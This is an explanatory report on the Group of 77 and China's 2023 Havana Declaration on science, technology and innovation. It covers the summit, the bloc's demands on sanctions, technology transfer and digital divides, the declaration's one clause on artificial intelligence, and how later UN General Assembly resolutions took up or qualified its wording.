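# The Havana Declaration of 2023: the Group of 77 and China on science, technology and innovation

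## What was the Havana summit, and what standing does its declaration have?

The Havana Declaration is a 47-paragraph statement on science, technology and innovation. The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, adopted it on 16 September 2023, at the end of a two-day summit in Havana. In it, the bloc's leaders asked for access to technology, money to build up research in poorer countries, and an end to economic sanctions. The declaration mentions artificial intelligence only once. It is relevant to AI governance because the same bloc later negotiated UN texts that deal with AI, and its members had agreed in Havana to prepare a common position for some of those talks.

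### The Group and its chair

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. The Group now has 134 members but has kept its original name. It says its purpose is to promote its members' collective economic interests and enhance their "joint negotiating capacity" in the UN system. One country chairs the Group for a year and acts as its spokesman, and the chair rotates among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay is the chair in 2026.

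Cuba's turn to chair the Group came in 2023. The Group's foreign ministers had elected it by acclamation the previous September, after the Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed its candidacy (OnCuba News, 2022, *Cuba presidirá el próximo año el Grupo de los 77 más China*). Cuba's foreign minister accepted the office on 12 January (Rodríguez, 2023, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Bruno Rodríguez Parrilla, Minister of Foreign Affairs*). For the rest of the year, Cuban diplomats spoke in UN meetings for the whole bloc as well as for Cuba. Five days after the summit, for instance, the minister addressed a preparatory meeting for the UN's Summit of the Future on the Group's behalf (Rodríguez, 2023, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*).

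The words "and China" reflect China's unsettled membership. The bloc lists China as a member, while China maintains that it is not one and merely supports the Group's mission, as DW's *G77 summit in Cuba calls for new global order* (2023) noted. Chinese officials speak of the Group as separate from China. In June 2023 one of them promised "full support for G77" in the Group of 77's *G77 25th Anniversary Remarks by China* (2023), and China's envoy in Havana made proposals for cooperation "between the G77 and China". The double name lets the two issue joint positions without settling whether China is a member.

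A common text helps the smallest members most. A mission with a handful of diplomats cannot follow every committee in New York, Geneva and Vienna, and on its own it has little to bargain with in a hard drafting dispute. The Maldives Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Organisations* connects the country's membership with joint negotiating capacity, and mentions its part in talks on the UN budget and on climate change. Guyana's prime minister likewise told the summit that the Group would reach its goals on the basis of its unity and solidarity (Phillips, *Statement by Honourable Prime Minister Brigadier (Ret’d), Mark Phillips*). But Claudia Marin, a Cuban researcher on international politics, told Brasil de Fato that the range of views and interests in so large a group makes consensus difficult. Negotiators in that position tend to reuse wording that everyone has already accepted,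 and the Havana text contains a good deal of it.

### How Cuba came to call the summit

Cuba first raised the idea of a summit on 3 May 2023, at a UN forum in New York on science and technology for development. In *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, its ambassador, Peñalver (2023), said Cuba was considering holding the summit in Havana in September. He said science and technology were a priority for the Group because of the "growing technological marginalization of developing countries".

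The same speech contained a long list of obstacles to development, including an unjust economic order, foreign debt, sanctions, inflation and the digital divide, and ended the list with the complaint that there was "no clear roadmap so far" for addressing them. Most of that list, and the complaint about the roadmap, appear in paragraph 4 of the declaration. The Group was therefore already using some of the declaration's language in May, before the leaders adopted it in September, so a phrase that a later statement shares with the declaration may be older than the summit.

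Cuba had its own reasons for the theme. It had developed its own COVID-19 vaccines, and its president describes his administration as a "government management system based on science and innovation". Peñalver had told the May forum that such a system of governance was essential. In paragraph 20, the leaders encourage "science and innovation-based governance" at national and local levels, "as appropriate". Cuba seems to have put part of its domestic programme into the common text, in wording mild enough for everyone else to accept.

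The drafting was well advanced before the leaders met. Prensa Latina's *G77+China Summit to address demands from Southern countries* says the Cuban foreign minister described the draft to reporters on 13 September as "progressive and universal in scope". In his speech, Phillips praised a formulation from the outcome document, repeating it almost word for word. The speeches are therefore better evidence of what governments wanted to emphasise than of how the text was drafted.

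### What the host and the UN argued

Cuba's president opened the meeting on 15 September by asking guests to forgive the shortcomings of an "austere summit", which he blamed on the six-decade US embargo. He argued in Díaz-Canel (2023), *Statement by H.E. Miguel Díaz-Canel Bermúdez, President of the Republic of Cuba*, that science could now provide a decent life for practically everyone, but that the rules governing knowledge prevent it. He said that patents turn knowledge into a commodity, that rich countries recruit professionals whom poor countries paid to train, and that foreign investment usually arrives without any transfer of know-how.

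He backed this with figures, many of them from UN agencies:

- Ten economies account for 90% of patents in advanced digital production technologies and 70% of the exports directly related to them.
- In the least developed and landlocked developing countries 36% of people use the internet, against 92% in the industrialised world.
- A smartphone costs 2% of average monthly income in America, 39% in sub-Saharan Africa and 53% in South Asia.
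- Less than 2% of official development assistance goes to science, technology and innovation.
- Bringing everyone into the digital economy would take at least $428 billion of investment by 2030, which he compared to 19% of one year's military spending worldwide.

Some of Díaz-Canel's numbers do not fit a story of North against South. He said that 93% of research spending takes place in the G20 countries, but the G20 includes China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. He also said that Asia received about two-thirds of the world's applications for intellectual property in 2021, with growth in China as the main driver, while Africa received 0.6%. These figures also show a wide gap within the bloc, which he did not dwell on. He gave more attention to the United States, telling the delegates that its government blocks Cuban researchers from many scientific websites.

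UN Secretary-General António Guterres accepted much of the diagnosis, telling the summit in Spanish that "the world is failing developing countries". In *Science, Technology, Innovation ‘Can Forge Solidarity, Solve Common Problems’*, he said that richer countries had hoarded vaccines during the pandemic and that Africans pay three times the global average for data. He also asked the governments present for several things, beginning with good governance at home.

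His most specific appeal concerned the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology that he had proposed and that member states were to negotiate over the following year. He urged the Group's members to "play a leading role" in it, arguing that "the wealthy and the privileged" should not be the only ones to decide how technology is governed. He also said that he was setting up an advisory body on AI, which would include experts from Group countries and report before the end of the year on options for governing the technology. He counted on the Group to raise developing countries' interests.

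Other speakers raised AI too, and it got more attention in the speeches than in the declaration. China's envoy named it as a field for cooperation, and Phillips asked for international help with the legal and ethical questions around it. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, expected it to make industry in developing countries more productive, according to the text on his website.

### Attendance and criticism

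The summit drew more than 1,300 participants from 116 countries, including 31 heads of state or government and 12 vice-presidents, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Declaration of the Summit of Heads of State of the G77+China* (2023), which reprints a Cuban report. It lists 46 countries from Africa, 34 from Asia, 33 from Latin America and the Caribbean and three from Europe. OnCuba News' *Califican de exitosa la cumbre del G77+China*, which draws on the Spanish news agency EFE, gives the same totals and attributes them to the organisers.

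Held's *Cuban summit calls for global multilateralism* (2023), in China Daily, reported representatives from more than 130 member countries and regions, which is more than the hosts counted. On the opening day, the Associated Press reported in Newsday's *UN calls for more fairness for developing nations at a G77 summit* (2023) that "only a few delegations were led by their presidents". This is compatible with the organisers' figure of 31 leaders among 116 delegations, which is a little over a quarter, and the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, spoke only on the second day. The 116 also measures attendance, not membership. The figure of 33 covers every state in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Mexico, which was then outside the Group. Mexico had left in 1994 after joining the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, and its foreign minister said at the summit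 that it was interested in returning, as The Yucatan Times' *Mexico rejoins G77+China multilateral forum* (2023) reported.

Xi Jinping did not attend and sent Li Xi, a member of the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee, as his special representative. The China-Global South Project's *G77 Gathering Reinforces the Talking Points of China’s Global South Diplomacy* ranks Li seventh in the party and calls him the most senior official China had sent to the Group in recent years. In his speech, *Working Together for Stronger Solidarity, Greater Development, and Closer South-South Cooperation* (Li, 2023), he attacked unilateral sanctions and "decoupling", promised that no developing country would be left behind in new technologies, and pointed to a $4 billion Chinese fund for development and South-South cooperation.

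Critics focused more on the host than on the declaration. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported in Peralta's *Politics took center stage at a gathering of 77 developing nations* (2023) that the leaders had gathered to discuss science and technology but that geopolitics had taken over. Human rights groups made the more serious complaint of repression. CIVICUS Monitor's *Government authorities crack down on activists and journalists during the G77+China Summit* (2023) cites the legal group Cubalex, which documented 134 acts of repression in summit week, including police surveillance of activists' homes. State security agents detained the journalist Henry Constantín Ferreiro on the opening day and released him on 19 September. The independent Cuban outlet 14ymedio, in *Guarded Streets and Arrest of Opponents* (2023), reported preventive arrests in the provinces and internet outages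 across the country, even though digital access was one of the summit's topics.

At the closing press conference, Cuba responded to a different objection, the cost of holding such an event during a deep economic crisis. OnCuba News reported that Rodolfo Benítez, a senior foreign ministry official, called the summit necessary, urgent and very productive, and blamed US sanctions for Cuba's "serious financial limitations".

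### A political commitment

The declaration is not legally binding. A treaty binds states because they consent to it, usually by signing and ratifying it, and the Group of 77's *Havana Declaration on “Current Development Challenges”* (2023) has no clause on signature, ratification or entry into force. The leaders also did not set up a body to check compliance. In paragraph 45 they "reaffirm" their commitment to implement the declaration's concrete measures at national and international levels, but a government that does nothing would disappoint its partners without breaking any law.

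Many of the demands are also addressed to developed countries, UN agencies or the "international community", which even a treaty among the Group's members could not have obliged to act. The declaration contains fewer measures that the members could carry out themselves. They agreed to hold regular meetings of their science ministers, revive a dormant body called the Consortium on Science, Technology and Innovation for the South, and make 16 September a day for science in the South. They also agreed to request a high-level event on the subject during the General Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025.

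Within the Group, the 2023 meeting also ranked below the South Summit, the supreme decision-making body, which met in Havana in 2000, in Doha in 2005 and, for the third time, in Kampala in January 2024. The 2023 meeting was a separate summit on a single theme. Even so, heads of state and government adopted its declaration, and the Group includes it in its official list of declarations.

### How it became a UN document

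On 26 September 2023 Pedro Luis Pedroso Cuesta, the ambassador who coordinated Cuba's chairmanship, sent the declaration to the Secretary-General. In his covering letter, Pedroso (2023), *Lettre datée du 26 septembre 2023, adressée au Secrétaire général*, he asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a document of the General Assembly. The UN circulated it as A/78/393, which means document 393 in the series for the Assembly's 78th session. Circulation of this kind involves no vote and does not make a bloc's position the UN's position.

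Pedroso asked for the declaration to be circulated under thirteen agenda items. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 September 2023 from the Representative of Cuba* (2023) lists these items, which range from information technology, macroeconomic policy and development finance to agriculture, economic sanctions and the UN's own budget for 2024. He did not explain the choice, but the Assembly debates and drafts resolutions item by item, so delegates working on any of the thirteen subjects have the declaration among their papers and can cite it by its document number. A draft United Nations resolution later tabled in the name of the Group's members cites the declaration in a footnote as the annex to A/78/393.

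### The negotiations it was meant for

The leaders tied the declaration to three UN processes that were under way when they met. One was the 2030 Agenda, the plan that the General Assembly adopted in 2015, with seventeen Sustainable Development Goals to reach by 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. The summit fell at the Agenda's halfway point, days before a UN meeting to review progress, and in paragraph 11 the leaders noted that the world was "still far off track".

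The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) took place in two stages, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. It produced the UN's basic texts on bringing the internet and other communications technology to everyone. A twenty-year review, WSIS+20, was due in 2025.

The Global Digital Compact was the newest of the three and had no text yet. Governments intended to adopt it at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, along with a broader "Pact for the Future". In a resolution from late 2023, the United Nations looked forward to the Compact as a way to bridge digital divides.

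In paragraph 14 the leaders agreed to work towards "a strong and concerted position" of the Group in the WSIS review, the Compact and the Summit of the Future. The next paragraph makes the Geneva and Tunis texts the source of the guiding principles for digital cooperation. The leaders also recalled that the Tunis text had recognised the developing world's special need for funding. The Group would therefore enter talks on a new agreement with these two earlier texts as its starting point.

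## What did the declaration call unfair, and what did it demand on technology transfer?

The Group went into those negotiations with the position its leaders had set out in Havana. They argued that the world economic order works against developing countries, that sanctions and technological monopolies make this worse, and that richer states should provide money and technology. The UN General Assembly has since adopted some of the same wording, but its text puts a condition on technology transfer that the declaration does not.

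### The economic order

In paragraph 4, the Group of 77 leaders blamed "the current unfair international economic order" for the major challenges facing developing countries. The Spanish original uses *injusto*, which can also mean "unjust". The leaders did not define this order or name the rules that make it unfair. They said the challenges it generates had become most acute because of a long list of recent troubles, including the pandemic, rising interest rates and foreign debt. The list is decent evidence that things had got worse, but weaker evidence that the economic order was to blame, since some of the items, such as sand and dust storms, would hurt a poor country under any economic rules.

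The leaders came closer to a causal explanation in paragraph 6, where they called for "comprehensive reform of the international financial architecture", meaning the institutions and rules through which states borrow and get help in a crisis. They wanted developing countries to have more seats in decision-making bodies, and expected this to improve their access to science and technology. They did not explain how, but the connection is easy to infer. A government that pays high interest on its debt has less to spend on laboratories and universities, and it has little influence over the terms if other states hold most of the votes.

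A general call for financial reform has wide support. In November 2025 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, voted on the Group's draft on the international financial system. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) records 167 votes in favour, including those of every European Union member. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against, and eight states abstained. The Group's draft on foreign debt received much less support the next day, with 126 votes in favour and 49 abstentions.

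### Sanctions

The Group uses the term "unilateral coercive measures" for economic sanctions that a state imposes without the authority of the UN Security Council. In paragraph 8 the leaders rejected such sanctions against developing countries, along with laws that have "extraterritorial impact", meaning that a state applies them to people and companies outside its borders. The leaders wanted all such measures eliminated immediately. Because of these laws, a European supplier of laboratory equipment might turn down an order from Havana for fear of a penalty in the United States, even if no European law forbids the sale.

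The declaration says that sanctions violate the principles of the UN Charter and "severely impede" science and technology. Paragraph 9 adds that they harm human rights, including the right to food, and cut countries off from health care, humanitarian aid and "nationally owned assets", which would cover central bank reserves frozen abroad. Sanctions could plausibly hinder research where a laboratory depends on imported instruments, software or foreign payments, but the declaration doesn't indicate how large the effect is, and it gives no figures or cases for its other claims about sanctions.

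The United States rejects the argument altogether. Acheson (2025), in *US Mission to the UN Takes Aim at Human Rights, Gender, Disarmament*, summarises a US position paper from the end of December 2025. In it, the United States dismisses as false and misleading any claim that its sanctions worsen suffering or undermine development. It also denies the existence of a "right to development", one of the rights that the leaders had said sanctions damage. Acheson writes for a disarmament campaign and fiercely criticises these positions.

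Other Western governments are more divided. In November 2025 the Second Committee adopted the Group's draft against unilateral economic measures by 123 votes to 15, with 39 abstentions. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and six EU members were among those that voted against it, while Japan and the other EU members abstained. The Group has enough votes to pass such a text on its own, but it has not persuaded the states that impose most of the sanctions.

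### Monopolies and access to equipment

In paragraph 10, the declaration's sharpest passage on technology, the leaders rejected "technological monopolies and other unfair practices" that hinder developing countries. They also said that states with a dominant position in information and communication technologies, including the internet, should not use them for "containment and suppression" of other states' legitimate development. They addressed this demand to governments and did not ask anyone to break up or regulate the large technology companies, although companies own much of the technology in question.

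In paragraph 33, the leaders stated the same idea much more broadly, saying that "no restrictions should be imposed" on developing countries' access to materials, equipment and technology for information and communication. They made no exception for equipment with military uses, which governments often cite to justify export controls.

Neither paragraph names a country or a measure, but the wording of paragraph 33 covers export controls like those the United States imposed in October 2022 on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Those controls restricted sales to China, which describes itself as a developing country. They matter for AI because developers need large numbers of such chips to train the most capable models. Most members of the Group could not afford a large data centre even without export controls, so the price of equipment is a more immediate obstacle for them.

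Paragraph 7, between the paragraphs on finance and those on sanctions, is gentler in tone. It calls for "win-win" cooperation in science based on "joint contributions and shared benefits". Paragraph 10 also ends with a positive request, for an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment" for scientific and technological development. The UN took up this phrase more than anything else in the passage.

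### What the leaders asked for

The main request is in paragraph 32, where the leaders urged developed countries to mobilise "means of implementation", the UN's term for the money, technology and training needed to carry out agreed goals. They wanted this to come from "new, additional, and predictable resources", but did not specify an amount or a deadline. Additional money comes on top of existing aid instead of replacing it, and predictable money allows a ministry to plan a research programme over several years.

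The declaration asked for health technology and know-how so that developing countries could manufacture vaccines, medicines and tests themselves. It also asked for technology to deal with climate change and to provide food, clean water and energy. Paragraph 39 suggested an international technology framework with preferential access for developing countries.

On aid, the Group insisted in paragraph 36 that developed countries meet their "historical commitment". It did not state the figure, but presumably meant the target of 0.7% of national income that the General Assembly set in 1970. The United States had already objected to such language in November 2019, when its delegate told the Assembly's Second Committee that his government did not accept a text urging developed countries to increase aid and preferred to emphasise other forms of development finance. He added that "predictable" had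 no agreed international definition, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 25th meeting* (2020).

The leaders were more cautious about intellectual property than the Cuban president, who had attacked patents in his opening speech. In paragraph 23 they accepted that intellectual property rights should promote innovation, and asked only for use of the "flexibilities" in existing international obligations, "where applicable". The best-known of these is the compulsory licence, which World Trade Organization rules already permit. It allows a government to let a local manufacturer make a patented product without the owner's consent, normally in return for a payment. However, the owner does not have to explain how to make the product, and a complicated vaccine or chip is hard to copy from the patent alone. This is one reason the leaders asked for know-how as well as rights.

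In paragraph 37 the leaders also agreed to strengthen South-South cooperation, meaning cooperation among developing countries, and encouraged discussion of "new platforms" for it. Paragraph 38 adds "triangular" cooperation, in which a richer country or an international agency supports a project between developing countries. Mexico and Japan had complained in 2019 that a UN resolution on South-South cooperation left out triangular cooperation. The leaders insisted that countries of the South must lead triangular projects and that support should come at their request. They presented all of this as an addition to help from the North, which they still expected.

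### The dispute over "mutually agreed terms"

The leaders said in paragraph 11 that technology transfer to developing countries "will be critical" to speeding up the 2030 Agenda. In resolution 80/147, adopted in December 2025, the General Assembly used nearly the same sentence but qualified technology transfer with the words "on mutually agreed terms". The resolution's wording comes from the draft in the United Nations' *Report of the Second Committee* (2025).

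Suppose a public laboratory in Ghana wants to produce a Swiss company's diagnostic test. If both governments have endorsed the sentence in paragraph 11, Ghana can say that Switzerland called this kind of transfer critical and should help bring it about. If the sentence includes the four extra words, Switzerland can reply that it supports any transfer the company agrees to. Switzerland has then kept to the text even if the company refuses or asks a price the laboratory cannot pay.

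The history of the text suggests that the Group took the UN's sentence and strengthened it, rather than that the UN weakened the Group's. The General Assembly had been adopting resolutions on science and technology for development for twenty years. A footnote in the Group's draft on the international day, which the United Nations circulated, lists twelve of them, from resolution 58/200 to resolution 76/213 of December 2021, the latest available at the time of the summit. The Assembly adopted the next in the series, resolution 78/160, *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2023), on 19 December 2023, three months after the summit, so the drafters in Havana could not have copied it.

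The grammar of paragraph 11 suggests that the drafters did copy from another text. The sentence begins "We further note", but the clause on technology transfer begins "and recognizes", which fits "The General Assembly" but not "We". Most likely, someone pasted in a sentence from an Assembly resolution or a similar UN text and forgot to change one verb. If the older sentence already contained the four words, the Group removed them in Havana and the Assembly later kept to its usual formula. The slip doesn't show which resolution the drafters used, and it could also be a translator's mistake, as the original is in Spanish.

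Supporters of the qualifier argue from the owner's rights. They say a company spends money on research because it expects to earn it back by selling or licensing the results. If governments could force the company to hand over those results, it would have less reason to invent the next product, and poor countries would eventually lose too. The US delegate made this argument in 2019, during a discussion of a resolution on culture. He objected to calls that undermine "incentives for innovation", such as calls for technology transfer that is not "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms". He also said that the UN was the wrong place to deal with such matters, and that nobody should expect his country to heed its decisions on them.

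The United States has used the argument even where lives depend on the technology. When it opposed a UN declaration on HIV and AIDS, Ambassador Tammy Bruce expressed "deep concern" about clauses that encourage technology transfer to help countries produce their own treatments, according to IIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. She argued that governments must respect intellectual property protections.

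The Group's case rests on unequal bargaining power. If a few states and companies dominate a technology, as the leaders claimed in paragraph 10, a poor country cannot buy it elsewhere, and its agreement to a high price does not show that the price is fair. The qualifier also adds little in practice, since companies can already license technology on terms that suit them. The Group protested against caveats of this kind in UN talks in December 2023. In September 2025 Iraq's delegation, speaking for the Group, called for technology transfer "on preferential and concessional terms", meaning better terms than the market offers. It warned that new technologies, including AI, could otherwise reinforce "structural dependencies".

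Both sides have a point, and their demands conflict less than the drafting disputes suggest. A rich government could pay a company for a licence and pass it on cheaply, so that the company would get terms it had agreed to and the buyer would get a concession. This would take public money, most naturally from the new funds requested in paragraph 32. The argument about incentives is also stronger for new products with a large market in rich countries than for older technology or products that companies sell mainly to the poor. The declaration does not make these distinctions or specify who should pay the owner.

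### What the General Assembly adopted

The Assembly took up the Group's proposal for a commemorative day first. On 9 January 2024 it adopted resolution 78/259, which made 16 September an international day, according to the UN's page on the occasion. This is the clearest case of a UN resolution taking wording from the declaration. The Group's draft cites the declaration and repeats the concern from paragraph 32 about disparities between developed and developing countries. The resolution also contains the call for an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment" from paragraph 10. A state can support this call without accepting the attack on monopolies and "containment" that precedes it in the declaration.

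Resolution 80/147 went through a longer negotiation. Iraq presented a first draft for the Group, a diplomat from El Salvador led informal talks on it, and a Peruvian vice-chair of the Second Committee then submitted the negotiated version. The committee adopted that version on 24 November 2025 by 177 votes to 2, with no abstentions, and the Group withdrew its own draft. China, Cuba and Iraq voted in favour, accepting the words "on mutually agreed terms" in return for a text with broad support. The full Assembly took up the committee's texts on 15 December, in a session delayed by procedural disputes, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, and passed the resolution by 180 votes to 2.

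Only the United States and Argentina opposed the text in the committee. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the US delegate said Washington was disengaging from most of the committee's resolutions because it considered them repetitive, wasteful and remote from the UN's main task of keeping the peace. The delegate gave almost the same statement after votes on sustainable transport and on sand and dust storms. The statement included no specific objection on science or technology transfer, and the text already contained the qualifier that the United States had defended in 2019.

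Argentina, one of the Group's founding members, did not explain this vote separately. The next day, in a general statement on the committee's resolutions, its delegate said that many of them were far from the real needs of development and duplicated other work. The delegate said the committee should concentrate on economic growth and free markets, and recalled that the 2030 Agenda is not legally binding and that Argentina had withdrawn from the Pact for the Future.

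The European Union supported the resolution and regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on a text that states normally adopt by consensus. But it had a reservation about the phrase from paragraph 10, which was repeated in the preamble. Denmark's delegation, speaking for the EU, said that the bloc was committed to an "open, fair and inclusive environment", leaving out "non-discriminatory". It explained in the European Union's *EU Explanation of Position* (2025) that this word could be read as undermining "legitimate policy instruments" that lawfully treat countries differently. The EU did not say which instruments it meant, but export controls and limits on who may join publicly funded research would both fit. If it meant these, the EU read the word as an objection to technology restrictions, which the leaders had stated explicitly in Havana.

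### The high-level event and the Group's own plans

In paragraph 44, the leaders requested a high-level event focused on the needs of developing countries. In UN usage, "high-level" normally means that ministers or heads of government are expected. The Group still wanted this meeting when the Assembly's eightieth session opened. At the Group's event for the international day on 16 September 2025, Iraq's delegation said the Havana summit had mandated the meeting and the Group was preparing for it.

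On 5 May 2026 the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, which coordinates the UN's work on development, held a joint special meeting on science, technology and young entrepreneurs. A UN transcript confirms that it took place, since the opening speaker at the next day's session recalled an event held "yesterday" with the Assembly's president. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, the meeting marked the start of the UN's annual forum on science and technology, convened by the council's president, Lok Bahadur Thapa.

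This was probably the Assembly's modest response to the Group's request. It fell within the right session, and the President of the Assembly took part. *Joint Special Meeting under the theme "From Digital Inclusion to Innovation"*, a notice reproduced on a blog about the international day, cites resolution 80/147 as the meeting's basis. The Group had asked for an event about what should be done for developing countries, but the notice lists two subjects, the challenges of developing countries and innovation by young people. It attributes the focus on digital inclusion and youth entrepreneurship to a priority of the council's president, and does not mention Havana.

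The plans that members could have carried out by themselves were vaguer. In paragraph 41 the leaders "reaffirm" a decision to revive their dormant science consortium, COSTIS, which they had evidently made before but not carried out. They urged members to "outline strategies" for making the consortium work, but gave it no budget, host or starting date. Science ministers were to meet "regularly, as appropriate", with no schedule set. Iraq's delegation mentioned neither the consortium nor the ministers' meetings when it recalled the summit's results in a short anniversary speech in September 2025. That is weak evidence that nothing had happened, but a working consortium would have been an obvious thing to mention on a day devoted to science in the South.

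## What did the declaration say about digital divides and artificial intelligence?

The declaration discusses digital technology mostly in paragraph 31, which deals with unequal access to data and internet connections and ends with the only mention of AI. Some other paragraphs are also relevant to AI. In paragraphs 13 to 15 the leaders chose the older UN texts that should guide digital cooperation, and in paragraph 39 they proposed a framework to give developing countries advanced technology on better terms.

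### Data and connectivity

In paragraph 31 the leaders reaffirmed the vision of an "inclusive, people-centered and development-oriented information society". Governments had used the same adjectives in the opening paragraph of WSIS's *Declaration of Principles* (2003), adopted in Geneva.

The leaders then called for urgent action on digital divides and on "inequalities in data generation, infrastructure and accessibility". The Spanish version published by the Group of 77 attaches all three nouns to data, though "infrastructure" in the English could also mean cables and phone masts. So the leaders were concerned with who produces data, who has the equipment to store and move it, and who can access it. A country can have good mobile coverage and still do badly on all three, for example if foreign companies collect its citizens' data and keep it on servers abroad.

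The passage probably originated in the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2022), in which the Group's foreign ministers complained of "digital divides and data inequalities" within and among countries. They were mainly worried about official statistics, which governments had needed urgently during the pandemic, and they wanted national statistical offices to take the lead. In Havana, the leaders left out the statistical offices, which made the wording broad enough to also cover the large amounts of data that AI developers need.

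The leaders also acknowledged divides within countries, including those affecting remote and rural communities. A government bears some of the responsibility when its capital has fast internet and its villages have no signal. But the leaders addressed their call to the "international community" and UN bodies, and did not promise to address these divides at home.

The leaders asked for "affordable and reliable" internet connections, but paragraph 31 set no date or price. Peñalver had explained the Group's view in March 2023, when he said that 96% of people without internet access live in developing countries. He blamed missing infrastructure, expensive equipment and a lack of digital skills, and wanted faster progress towards universal access by 2030.

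### The clause on AI

The leaders urged "the creation of the necessary conditions" to ensure "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". They did not say what these conditions were or who should create them.

The leaders probably used "reliable" to mean that an AI system performs dependably, since they used the same adjective for internet connections earlier in the sentence, though the Spanish word, *fiable*, can also mean "trustworthy". For example, a system that reads chest X-rays would be reliable for a hospital in Malawi if it worked as well on the hospital's patients and its ageing X-ray machine as it did in the developer's tests.

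"More equitable" access would mean that the hospital can afford the system. Under more equitable development, Malawian researchers would help build such systems as well as buy them. The word "more" implies that the present distribution is unfair, but the leaders did not specify how much fairer it should become.

"Ethical" is the vaguest of the three. In the hospital it might cover patients' consent, the privacy of their scans, or a rule that a doctor makes the final diagnosis. The closest thing to a standard is in the Geneva declaration, which the leaders endorsed in paragraph 15. In that declaration, governments agreed that the use of information technology should respect human rights and personal privacy, and called for preventive measures against abuses such as incitement to racism and human trafficking. They wrote it with the internet in mind, and it gives little guidance on machines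 that make diagnoses.

The leaders also did not define AI, distinguish high-risk uses from trivial ones, or mention the companies that develop it. Their aims can conflict. For example, the hospital would get its system sooner and more cheaply without testing it on local patients first, but nobody would know whether it was reliable.

### Women, open science and ethics

In paragraph 16 the leaders called for women's "full, equal and meaningful" participation in science and technology. They expected this to help close the gender digital divide, the gap between men and women in access to digital technology, and to help address "the risks and challenges emerging from the use of technologies". That phrase is the declaration's only general reference to technological risk. The leaders did not name any of the risks or explain how women's participation would reduce them, although a more varied group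 of developers might well notice harms that others overlook.

In paragraph 21, the declaration supported "open-science models" so that citizens can read research results and scientific information. In paragraph 22, it advocated the ethical and responsible development and use of science, technology and innovation in general. This includes AI, but it doesn't make the word "ethical" in paragraph 31 any more specific.

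### Why the leaders returned to Geneva and Tunis

In paragraph 15 the leaders relied on the Geneva and Tunis texts instead of asking for new principles to suit a new agreement. An advantage of the old texts was that rich countries had already accepted points in them that they might not concede again.

In paragraphs 13 and 14, the leaders asked for the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) process to fit closely with the 2030 Agenda and the Addis Ababa Action Agenda, the UN's 2015 agreement on paying for development. Funding was already an issue in WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), in which governments agreed that "market forces alone" could not guarantee developing countries' full participation in the market for digital services, and recommended making finance more predictable. The Group was still pressing developed countries on the Tunis funding provisions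 during the later WSIS+20 review, according to CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*.

Both WSIS texts also call authority over internet-related public policy "the sovereign right of States". In Tunis, governments agreed that they should all have an equal role in international internet governance and called for "enhanced cooperation" to let them exercise it. In April 2023 a G77 statement complained that this cooperation had never really happened. The Group can therefore present its demand for more influence as a request that others keep an old promise.

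The Geneva declaration is also useful on sanctions, because it urges states to avoid unilateral measures that hinder development. However, it only covers measures "not in accordance with international law", and states that impose sanctions generally say theirs are lawful.

Building on agreed texts was also practical. At the first consultation on the Global Digital Compact, in January 2023, Pedroso asked the organisers to allow for the limits of small delegations. He wanted the process to stay under governments' control and not duplicate the work of WSIS.

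Some civil society groups agreed with this approach. The Global Digital Justice Forum argued in its *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* that the Compact should build on the WSIS outcomes and recognise the legitimate role of governments. It opposed giving companies an equal footing with states, a practice it believed had entrenched corporate power, but it also wanted a strong role for civil society.

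The old texts have drawbacks for the Group. In Tunis, governments supported technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a qualifier missing from paragraph 11 of the Havana Declaration. A state that wants the qualifier back can quote a text the leaders reaffirmed. The Tunis Agenda also keeps governments out of day-to-day technical operations and acknowledges that existing arrangements, led by the private sector, had "worked effectively". Opponents of more state control can cite these passages.

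### Preferential access to advanced technology

In paragraph 39 the leaders proposed "an international technology framework including the Global Digital Compact". It would give developing countries "preferential access" to relevant advanced technologies, build their productive capacity, and direct global research towards the Sustainable Development Goals. Some poor countries already receive similar preferences in trade, with reduced tariffs on their exports to rich markets. Preferential access to AI could mean cheaper licences or subsidised computing time, but the leaders did not specify the terms. They said only that the framework "should be considered", which does not commit anyone to creating it.

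The framework should also "end discriminatory restrictions". The leaders did not define these, but they probably meant export controls that let some countries buy a technology and refuse it to others. Pakistan objects to such controls. Arab News' *Pakistan calls for removal of technology restrictions to aid developing nations* reports that US controls limit its access to high-end technology that could also have military uses. An exporting government would reply that some buyers are more likely than others to divert the technology to military use. This demand, in paragraph 39, would still allow a control that applied equally to every buyer, whereas paragraph 33 opposes any restriction on developing countries' access to communications equipment.

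The Group's ministers had adopted almost the same text in December 2022, when Pakistan was chair. The outcome document of their meeting, G77 (2022), already mentions the framework, the preferential access and the discriminatory restrictions, and uses the words "should be considered". In February 2023 Pakistan (2023) proposed something bolder in its own name, a "Global technology compact" that governments would negotiate, but the Havana summit kept the milder wording.

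### What the Group had said about AI in May

The Group had also proposed the framework on 25 May 2023, at a UN consultation on AI and other emerging technologies. In G77's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), the Cuban diplomat Adiel Guevara Rodríguez repeated most of the December wording, but asked only that the Compact "consider and evaluate the need" for such a framework. Since he raised the framework in a session on AI, the "relevant advanced technologies" in paragraph 39 very likely include AI.

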